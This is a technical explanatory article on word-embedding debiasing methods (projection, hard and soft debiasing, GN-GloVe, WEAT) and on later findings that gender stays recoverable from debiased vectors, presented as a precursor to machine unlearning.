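# Word-embedding debiasing and early language-model detoxification as precursors of knowledge removal

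## Word vectors, language models and what it means to remove something

Word-embedding debiasing means changing the lists of numbers that represent words in language software so that they show less of a social bias, most often a gender bias. Language-model detoxification means reducing how often a text-generating model writes insulting, hateful or otherwise toxic text. Researchers began working on debiasing in 2015 and on detoxification around 2019. In both cases the chosen measure improved, but much of the targeted material could still be recovered. Knowledge removal, usually called machine unlearning, is the later attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data or facts. The methods and failures of the earlier work may resemble those of knowledge removal and may also have influenced them, though resemblance is much easier to establish than influence.

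### How contexts become a word vector

Software learns a word's vector, or embedding, from the contexts in which the word occurs. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the word "ongchoi" to explain why this works. Someone who reads of ongchoi sautéed with garlic, served over rice and eaten with salty sauces, and who has seen "spinach" and "chard" in the same contexts, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. Linguists in the 1950s developed this observation into the distributional hypothesis that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

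The simplest vector is a row of counts. For each occurrence of a word, a program looks at the four words on either side and tallies them. These are some of the textbook's counts from Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such rows point in the same direction:

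$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The dot product $v\cdot w$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing it by the vectors' lengths gives the cosine, and keeps frequent words, which have larger counts everywhere, from looking similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. The cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, and that of "digital" and "information" is 0.996.

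Count vectors are as long as the vocabulary and mostly zeros. The vectors that researchers later tried to debias are short, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and are learned through a prediction task. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two such tasks, predicting a word from its neighbours and predicting the neighbours from the word. The second is the skip-gram model. Its basic form computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, judged this impractical for vocabularies of 100,000 to 10 million words. They instead trained the model to distinguish real neighbours from random words, which takes less computation.

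Training then runs as follows. Every word starts with random numbers. The program takes a target word from running text, say "apricot", with a real neighbour, "jam", and draws a few noise words at random, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix". It estimates the probability that a candidate $c$ is a real neighbour of the target $w$ as

$$\sigma(c\cdot w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\cdot w}}$$

and shifts the numbers slightly so that this probability rises for "jam" and falls for the noise words. After many millions of such steps, words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. The yes-or-no question has by then served its purpose, and the vectors are what people keep.

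This procedure uses no labels, but the resulting vectors capture regular relations between words. In the best-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions of this type, with man–woman pairs such as "brother" and "sister" as one category. The effect is real but less exact than the "king" example suggests. Their search excluded the question's own words from the possible answers, and when they compared model designs trained on the same data, skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic questions correctly.

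The vectors for pairs such as "she" and "he" differ by a roughly constant offset, and the line along which they mainly differ is the gender direction. No single number in a vector represents gender, since the individual numbers have no clear interpretation. Removing gender from a word vector therefore requires finding a direction, and the removal is complete only if that direction holds all of the gender information.

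### From a representation to the next word

A skip-gram vector is the same wherever the word occurs. A language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, begins with a similar table of vectors but then recomputes them in context. In a transformer, the usual design, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, often between 12 and 96, and each layer updates the numbers at a position using the text before it. These intermediate lists of numbers are the model's representations. (Models in fact work on tokens, which may be pieces of words. The difference does not matter here.)

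At the top of the stack one list of numbers, $h$, summarises the text so far. The model takes its dot product with a stored vector for each word in the vocabulary, which gives each word a score, or logit, $u_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a" and the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2 for "fool", 1 for "teacher" and 0 for "nurse". Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

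The weights are the numbers that stay fixed while all this happens, including the table of word vectors and everything the layers use in their calculations. Training sets them by small adjustments, each of which raises the probability of the word that came next in some training text. Fine-tuning continues this training from the finished weights, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers use it to remove material from models and to check whether the material comes back.

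### Three places where material can be absent

In the three-word example, a developer can block "fool" by setting its logit to a very large negative number. Softmax then gives "teacher" 0.73 and "nurse" 0.27, and "fool" never appears. This removes the word only from the output. The layers still compute the same $h$ from the same weights, and lifting the block restores the old probabilities.

A developer can instead alter the representation, for instance by deleting a direction from $h$ so that a certain attribute no longer shows in it. This reaches deeper because every later calculation uses the altered numbers. But the earlier layers still compute the attribute, and anyone with the weights can run the model without the deletion.

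The third place is the weights. Absence there would be the most durable, but it is also the hardest to verify. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information among a model's parameters and delete it, as they could in a database. Nor can anyone tell by inspecting the parameters that the information is gone. The evidence has to be indirect, such as the model's outputs under many prompts, its representations, or how quickly the material returns under fine-tuning.

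Removing an attribute is simpler with word vectors than with language models, because the vector is both the stored weight and the representation, and there are no further layers that could recompute the attribute. Debiasing is the easy case in this sense, which is why its failures are informative.

### What a probe can establish

The standard tool for examining representations is the probe, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher runs labelled texts through a trained model, without changing its weights, and records the representations at some layer. A second, usually small, classifier then learns to predict a property of the text, such as the tense of its verb, from those representations. If it predicts well on new examples, the property is available in the representation.

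An accuracy of 87.8% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and Belinkov reviews several. Probes extract a surprising amount of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang proposed giving it a control task with shuffled labels, which it can solve only by memorising. Linear probes, which only weight and add the numbers in their input, tended to do much better on the real task than on the control, but the gap was often small for more complex probes.

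A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the result belongs to one classifier trained on one set of examples, and a different classifier may do better on the same vectors. Researchers have nonetheless often read low accuracy as a sign that the property is missing. This matters for removal claims, which commonly rest on a failed probe.

A probe may also find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with a task in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained some networks only on pairs where every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present 82.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on a network of the same design,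 trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, scored 82.9%. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When a network of this design started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to intervene on its representation. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from the representation and checked whether the model's predictions changed. Any damage to a representation may hurt predictions, so the design needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the checks in order: the property is present at the start, predictions get worse without it, they get worse by more than after deleting an equal amount of random information, and restoring the property recovers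 most of the performance. Amnesic probing thus uses concept removal as a measurement, and the quality of that measurement depends on how well the property is removed.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the most productive years of probing to between 2016 and 2019, but they urge care about what one can conclude from the mere presence of information. For a claim of removal, presence alone is a problem. If a small classifier can read an attribute from a model's representations, so can any later system trained on them, whether or not the original model ever used that attribute.

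### Suppression, removal and the retrained model

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that are both called unlearning. Targeted removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, while targeted suppression makes particular content less likely to appear in the outputs. They argue that most unlearning methods for generative models do targeted suppression. This includes filters around a model and also methods that fine-tune the model itself, since fine-tuning can change the weights a great deal without removing the material from them.

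That division sorts methods by their aims. To compare experiments, we need one based on the results of recovery tests. A recovery test is any procedure that tries to get the material back, such as a fresh probe or brief further training. Material is suppressed when it no longer appears by the chosen measure but a recovery test can still retrieve it. It is removed when no stated recovery test retrieves more than it would from a model that never trained on the material. The definition is limited to stated tests because a new test could still retrieve the material and overturn a claim of removal.

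Removal is better judged against a model that never trained on the material than against a score of zero. A model with no knowledge of a subject still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. One that got only 5% right would be avoiding the correct answers, which requires some trace of them. Retraining from scratch on filtered data shows how a model without the knowledge scores on a given test. It also supports a stronger argument for removal than any later edit can, because data that were never in the training set cannot have shaped the weights. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) accordingly describes the goal of unlearning as a model equivalent to the retrained one, or at least one that behaves like it.

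A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested unlearning methods by comparing their results with retrained networks. According to Liu, entrants received a small image network trained on faces, along with lists of which images to keep and which to forget. They had to produce 512 unlearned versions of it, which the organisers compared with 512 networks they had secretly retrained without the forgotten images. The large number allowed for the randomness of training. The winning entry scored about 0.12 on the organisers' scale, well short of the retrained networks' score of about 0.19, even though the network was tiny and entrants knew exactly which images to forget. A simple baseline, which ran training in reverse on the images to be forgotten, scored about 0.06.

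Retraining a large language model is often too expensive to try, and it also requires someone to decide what to filter out. Liu gives the example of the statement that Biden is the US president, which appears in countless forms across news, books and casual messages. A retrained model may also still produce the unwanted content. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues put the customary term for retraining, "gold standard", in quotation marks. Their example is a deleted phone number, which a model can still generate from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. An unlearned model that does the same has not necessarily failed, so the definition of removal requires no more than retraining would achieve.

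This standard is almost impossible to apply to gender. Deleting every text that bears on gender would leave little of an ordinary English corpus, so there is no practical retrained model to compare with. Work on debiasing has to use a different baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses without using the vectors.

### The order of events

The first method was projection, which researchers used in 2015 and 2016 to set the component of each word vector along a gender direction to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues published the best-known version in 2016. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that classifiers could still recover gender associations from debiased vectors. Work on detoxifying language models ran mainly from 2019 to 2022. From 2020 a common test was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for provoking toxic continuations. From 2022 researchers tried to make language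 models unlearn particular texts and facts, at first mostly for privacy and later to prevent access to hazardous knowledge.

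## Removing the gender direction from word vectors

In October 2015 a blog post about student reviews of professors set out a way to subtract gender from word vectors. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, had trained a skip-gram model, with 500 numbers per word, on about 14 million reviews from the website Rate My Professors. He wanted to see how words would relate to one another if the patterns that follow gender did not exist. To remove a direction $d$ from a word vector $w$, he subtracted the part of $w$ that lies along it:

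$$w' = w-\frac{w\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

Schmidt did this to every word in the vocabulary, first with the difference between "he" and "she" as $d$ and then with the difference between "man" and "woman". In the original vectors, the words nearest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards the nearest was "he", and "guy" had moved from 1,826th to about sixth. The two directions overlap, so the second subtraction restores a little of what the first removed. Removing several directions cleanly requires treating them together, as a subspace. Schmidt's main purpose was to study gendered language. He matched words that become close neighbours once gender is removed and found, for instance, that "genius" on the male side pairs with "goddess" on the female side.

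In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), who worked independently of Schmidt, worried that software built on word vectors would pass on stereotypes. For example, a search engine might rank John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name, because computing terms lie closer to male names. They wanted to remove the link between "receptionist" and female but keep the one between "queen" and female, whereas Schmidt's operation removes both because it is applied to every word.

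### From ten pairs to one direction

The word vectors came from a widely used set trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Most of the experiments used the vectors for 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, each vector scaled to length one.

A single pair of words gives an unreliable gender direction because words can have other meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can mean exempting something from a new regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two members and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for far more of the variation than any other, so they used it as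 the gender direction $g$.

They also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Whether a word's vector was closer to "she" or "he" predicted the word's gender 92% of the time for definitional words and 89% of the time for stereotypical ones. So the direction $g$ encodes both definitions and stereotypes, and its geometry cannot be used to tell which to delete.

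To measure bias they took a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral and averaged their overlap with $g$:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strictly the formula treats overlap with the gender direction. At $c=0$ any overlap counts as 1, and at $c=1$ the formula is a plain average of the overlaps. For 327 occupation words and $c=1$ the result was 0.08, a small overlap equivalent to an angle of about 85 degrees between a typical occupation word and the gender direction.

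### Neutralize, equalize and soften

The hard version of the method has two operations. Neutralize deletes a neutral word's component $w_B$ in the gender subspace $B$ (here just the line along $g$) and stretches what remains back to length one:

$$w:=\frac{w-w_B}{\|w-w_B\|}$$

DirectBias is then exactly zero. This is a matter of arithmetic, since the measure averages the very component that the operation deletes.

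Neutralizing alone does not make a word equally close to both members of a gendered pair, because the members may also differ in other ways. "Babysit" lies much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and part of that closeness runs outside $g$. Equalize deals with this by replacing whatever the two words have outside the gender subspace with their average, and then placing them symmetrically on either side of it. For a pair with mean $\mu$, whose part outside the subspace is $\nu=\mu-\mu_B$, each member becomes

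$$w:=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\|w_B-\mu_B\|}$$

An invented example in three dimensions shows the arithmetic, with gender as the first coordinate. Let "babysit" be (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), "grandmother" (0.36, 0.80, 0.48) and "grandfather" (−0.48, 0.80, 0.36). Neutralizing turns "babysit" into (0, 0.60, 0.80). Equalizing turns the grandparents into (0.43, 0.80, 0.42) and (−0.43, 0.80, 0.42). The similarities change as follows:

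| | babysit and grandmother | babysit and grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| original vectors | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| after Neutralize | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| after Equalize as well | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" still differ along $g$, so the analogy "she is to grandmother as he is to grandfather" still holds. But Equalize also removes distinctions that may be useful. A language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", and the equalized vectors no longer support that.

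The soft version is a compromise. It looks for one linear transformation $T$ of the whole vocabulary that minimizes

$$\|(TW)^\top(TW)-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(TB)\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $W$ are all the word vectors and those of $N$ the neutral ones. The first term penalizes changes to the dot products between words, and the second penalizes whatever neutral words still have in the gender subspace. A larger $\lambda$ buys more bias reduction at the price of more distortion. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2 and found that this version removed less of the stereotyping than the hard one.

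### Which words keep their gender

Neutralize leaves gender-specific words unchanged. To choose these words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched a dictionary for definitions containing words such as "female" or "husband" and picked 218 words from the results by hand. They acknowledged that the choice is subjective and should depend on the application. They classed clothing as neutral because people of every gender wear any given item, but exempted "beard" and "estrogen", although they noted that some women have beards and that men have some estrogen. The exempt list also includes "housewife", "ballerina" and "handyman", so these words kept whatever associations they had.

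To cover the full vocabulary of 3 million entries, they trained a linear classifier with the 218 words as gender-specific examples and used it to expand the list to 6,449 words. Its accuracy was above 99%, but fewer than 1% of the training words were gender-specific, so labeling every word neutral would have been about as accurate. Its F-score, which penalizes both missed words and false alarms, was 0.63 out of 1.

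Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the longer list included "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather". Using vectors trained on Wikipedia, they counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived debiasing with this list. It preserved 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, roughly the opposite of what was intended. When they chose the words by their own rule, the same projection preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones, so the difference came entirely from the choice of words. Their rule requires examples of stereotyped analogies, which gives it some advantage on this kind of test.

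### What the evaluation could detect

The main experiments of Bolukbasi and colleagues used the smaller vocabulary, where only the 218 hand-picked words were exempt, so the classifier's mistakes do not affect their best-known result. For that result they generated analogies to "she" and "he" automatically. A program scored every pair of words $x$ and $y$ that were reasonably close together by

$$\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\;x-y)$$

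and listed the 150 best. Ten crowd workers then judged each pair. Before debiasing, a majority of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs, among them nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. After hard debiasing the share was 6%, and the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The puzzle "he is to doctor as she is to what?" had given "nurse" and now gave "physician".

The method almost guarantees this drop. After equalizing, "she" and "he" differ only along $g$, and neutralized words have no component along $g$. Any pair of neutralized words therefore scores zero, so a pair such as nurse–surgeon cannot reach the list, even if the two vectors still differ in other gendered ways. The stereotyped pairs that remained, such as hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer, each contain a word exempt from neutralizing. Ethayarajh and colleagues called the evaluation "unorthodox"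 for a different reason, which is that generating new analogies does not show whether particular good ones survived or particular bad ones disappeared.

The vectors also stayed useful. On two benchmarks that compare the vectors' similarities with human ratings, scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and on an analogy benchmark they stayed at 57.0. A large change would have been surprising, because if two occupation words each have the average overlap of 0.08 with $g$, their shared gender component adds only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity. The stable scores also mean that most words hardly moved relative to each other.

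### Softball, football and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender might also shape relations among neutral words, which they called indirect bias. To illustrate it, they ranked occupations along the line between "softball" and "football". The softball end had "pitcher" first, followed by "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Pitchers play softball, but the only obvious link between "receptionist" and "softball" is that both words have female associations.

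To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they compared it before and after deleting the gender component:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ outside the gender subspace. If removing the gender component lowers the similarity of two words from 0.30 to 0.10, then $\beta$ is 0.67 and, by this measure, gender accounts for two thirds of their similarity. For "softball", $\beta$ was 67% with "receptionist", 35% with "waitress" and −1% with "pitcher". For "football", it was 31% with "businessman" and 42% with "maestro".

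After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined "pitcher" at the softball end, and "receptionist" and "waitress" moved down the ranking. This one re-ranked example is the only evidence on indirect bias after debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues described the improvement as qualitative and said they had no ground truth to test against. $\beta$ could not have served as one, because it is zero for any two neutralized words, whatever their vectors still share. "Bookkeeper" fell only from second place to fourth. Its $\beta$ with "softball" had been 20%, so by this measure most of the similarity had nothing to do with gender. But some of it may have been gender information stored outside $g$, which $\beta$ would count as unrelated to gender.

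### Compared with a corpus without gender

No practical retrained model exists for gender, but Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out in theory when projection would give the same result as training on unbiased text. Skip-gram training in effect fits the dot product of a word's vector $w$ and a neighbour's vector $x_c$ to an entry $M_{w,x}$ in a large table of how strongly words co-occur. They call "door" unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if its two entries in the table are equal. Suppose that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and that the vectors words have as neighbours are their ordinary vectors multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Then for any pair $x$ and $y$

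$$M_{w,x}-M_{w,y}=w\cdot(x_c-y_c)=\lambda\,w\cdot(x-y)$$

Removing the component of $w$ along $x-y$ makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries are equal, as they would be after training on a corpus in which the pair was treated alike.

This is a stronger justification than the 2016 paper offered, but it does not quite cover the 2016 method. The proof requires vectors at their original lengths and a subspace that contains every pair's difference, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all vectors to length one and kept only the first principal component. Real vectors also reproduce the table only approximately. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only for the listed pairs. A word unbiased between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", because the two pairs' difference vectors need not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues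 concluded that projection with a few pairs does not remove every trace of gender.

### Training gender into one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, moved the removal into training. They objected that mistakes in the list of neutral words carry over into the projected vectors, and that deleting gender outright loses information which medicine and social science need. Their method, GN-GloVe, modifies GloVe, a procedure that fits word vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. It splits each vector into a main part $w^{(a)}$ and a reserved part $w^{(g)}$, a single coordinate in their experiments, and minimizes

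$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe objective. $J_D$ pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition apart in the reserved coordinate. The last term keeps neutral words away from the gender direction in the main part:

$$J_E=\sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\left(v_g^\top w^{(a)}\right)^2$$

$\Omega_N$ is the set of neutral words, and $v_g$ is the average difference between the members of listed male–female pairs. The program recomputes $v_g$ at the start of each pass through the data. Anyone who wants neutral vectors can drop the reserved coordinate.

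GN-GloVe uses the 2016 definition of bias. $v_g$ is again a direction built from word pairs, and $J_E$ does not penalize gender information that lies elsewhere in the main part. Zhao and colleagues also measured success by the average size of occupation words' component along he–she, which was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. In a test of which of four word pairs best matched he–she, it selected the definitional pair, such as waiter–waitress, 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the hard-debiased vectors.

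They also ran a test that does not depend on a direction. Coreference systems work out which noun a pronoun refers to, as in "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." Zhao and colleagues trained one such system with each set of vectors and compared its F-scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with its scores on the same sentences after swapping the pronoun's gender:

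| Vectors | Fits the stereotype | Pronoun swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

This is better evidence than the analogy list, because neither method is guaranteed by its arithmetic to shrink the gap. Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap, as did GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate. GN-GloVe with the coordinate reduced it by about a third. The remaining gap could come from the vectors or from the system's own training texts, and the experiment does not separate the two.

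GN-GloVe requires training new vectors, which can take a lot of computation on a large corpus, as *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) points out. Later work mostly used existing vectors and varied how the gender direction was derived. Dev and Phillips derived theirs from common first names in 2019. A literature review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), doubted whether either approach would work for languages with grammatical gender, where nouns such as "table" also have a gender.

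### Associations between groups of words

Other researchers were measuring bias without a gender direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces reaction times with cosines. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$ it computes

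$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and compares the average for one group of target words with that for another, in units of standard deviation. The first draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, reported an effect of 1.81, out of a possible 2, for male names with career words and female names with family words. The choice of words can sway the test. Ethayarajh and colleagues made "door" more male than "curtain" by using "masculine" and "feminine" as the attributes, and more female by using "man" and "woman".

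The 2016 draft also showed that the vectors hold a lot of accurate information about gender. For 50 occupations, the strength of a word's female association correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued from such results that debiasing changes a system's information about the world, when what should change is how the system acts on that information. They called debiasing "fairness through blindness" and warned that prejudice could return through proxies, meaning other words that correlate with gender. They acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had at least considered this problem under the name "indirect bias". The gender associations that Gonen and Goldberg recovered in 2019 confirmed the warning about proxies.

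## How gender was recovered from debiased vectors

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both treat a word's gender bias as its component along a gender direction and reduce that component. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a word's gender association remained in the rest of its vector. They compared the Google News vectors before and after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe vectors with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. Words such as "mother" and "queen" would have made the task too easy, so they excluded the words each method's developers had listed as gendered. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They measured each word's original bias as its component along the he–she direction in the original vectors.

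### Clusters, neighbours, names and a classifier

In the first test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and split them into two clusters with k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using gender labels. They then checked how often the clusters matched the words' original bias.

Hard debiasing puts "nurse" at equal distances from "she" and "he", but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have female associations. Because of this clustering, Gonen and Goldberg also measured a word's bias by counting the male-biased and female-biased words among its nearest neighbours. They correlated this "bias by neighbours" with the word's original bias, first across the vocabulary and then for professions alone.

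They also trained a support vector machine to predict a word's original bias from its debiased vector, using a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries between classes. They took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, trained the classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Test | Google News, original | After hard debiasing | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
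|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with bias by neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Hard debiasing removed some gender information, since the classifier's errors on the 4,000 new words rose from 70 to about 445. With GN-GloVe, errors rose only from 54 to about 139, even though its clusters matched gender less well than the hard-debiased ones. The two tests can rank the methods differently because k-means finds only the main division among the vectors, while a classifier can use any difference that correlates with its labels.

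The remaining test was WEAT, the word-embedding association test of Caliskan and colleagues. Gonen and Goldberg used male and female first names because the debiasing methods handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. They tested whether the names were still associated with career or family words, mathematics or arts words, and science or arts words. After hard debiasing, the p-values were, in that order, 0 (as reported), 0.00016 and 0.0467. For GN-GloVe they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. All six results are significant at the 5% level, although the science result for hard debiasing is close to the threshold. Gonen and Goldberg gave no p-values for the original vectors, so the test shows that the associations survived but not how much they weakened.

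The 50% baseline for the classifier may be too strict. The 500 most male-biased words in the Google News vectors included "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female-biased ones included "bra" and "diets". Sports words would cluster in vectors trained on almost any news text, so part of the classifier's success may come from recognising topics. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) makes a related objection to the clustering measures, which capture how widely words with a similar bias are scattered but do not test for commonly understood stereotypes. Still, a topic that correlates with gender can act as a proxy for it in any software that uses the vectors, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had warned.

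Other researchers got similar results. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors and also tested GN-GloVe without its reserved gender coordinate. A linear classifier recovered the original bias with 92.5% accuracy from the hard-debiased vectors and 99.1% from GN-GloVe. Recovering the remaining gender information therefore does not require a nonlinear classifier, and GN-GloVe does not confine that information to its reserved coordinate. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in three sets of Dutch vectors.

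### Why neighbours stay neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg attributed these results to how little the debiasing changes. Most word pairs keep nearly the same similarity, so words that were grouped by gender stay grouped.

An invented example shows how gender can still be inferred from word vectors after the gender direction is removed. Let each word have three coordinates. The first is gender, with female as positive. The second is something that correlates with gender in the training text, such as how often a word occurs near talk of family and appearance. The third is unrelated to gender. For "nurse", projection removes the gender coordinate and leaves the other two, 0.6 and 0.53. The remaining vector has length $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.53^2}\approx 0.80$, so rescaling it to length one changes these coordinates to $0.6/0.80 = 0.75$ and $0.53/0.80 \approx 0.66$.

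| Word | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) | (0, 0.75, 0.66) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.7, 0.51) | (0, 0.81, 0.59) |
| engineer | (−0.5, −0.6, 0.62) | (0, −0.70, 0.72) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.5, 0.62) | (0, −0.63, 0.78) |

The gender coordinate is now zero for all four words, so DirectBias is zero too. But the second coordinate is positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "engineer" and "captain". A classifier that looks only at its sign gets every word right. The stretching has even made the second coordinate larger than it was. The cosines show the same grouping:

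| Pair | Original cosine | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and receptionist | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| engineer and captain | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| nurse and engineer | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| nurse and captain | −0.33 | 0.04 |
| receptionist and engineer | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| receptionist and captain | −0.33 | −0.05 |

The two groups have moved towards each other, but each word's nearest neighbour has not changed. The example exaggerates this movement because its gender coordinates are around 0.5 or 0.6, while the average for real occupation words is 0.08.

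Gonen and Goldberg's central point is that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. In the example, the first coordinate is a good indicator of which words are female-associated because it correlates with the second. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the second unchanged.

Dawkins's measurements on real vectors fit this account. Dawkins measured how much closer 32 adjectives with female associations, such as "lovely" and "hysterical", lay to female words than to male ones. When the comparison used words such as "she" and "he", the difference was 0.069 in the original GloVe vectors and practically zero after hard debiasing. When it used stereotyped occupations such as "nurse" and "doctor", the difference was 0.064 in the original vectors, 0.047 after hard debiasing and 0.066 in GN-GloVe.

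Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that a word's vector can be more gendered than the word is in the training text, which suggests where the correlated information comes from. For "nurse", the association went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vector, where negative means female. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while 200 randomly chosen neutral words showed practically no change. They attributed the increase to shared contexts, which can bring the vectors of two words close together even if the words seldom occur side by side, as with "Toronto" and "Melbourne". "Nurse" would then gain some of its female association through all the words that share its contexts, and there is no reason to expect this information to lie along a single line.

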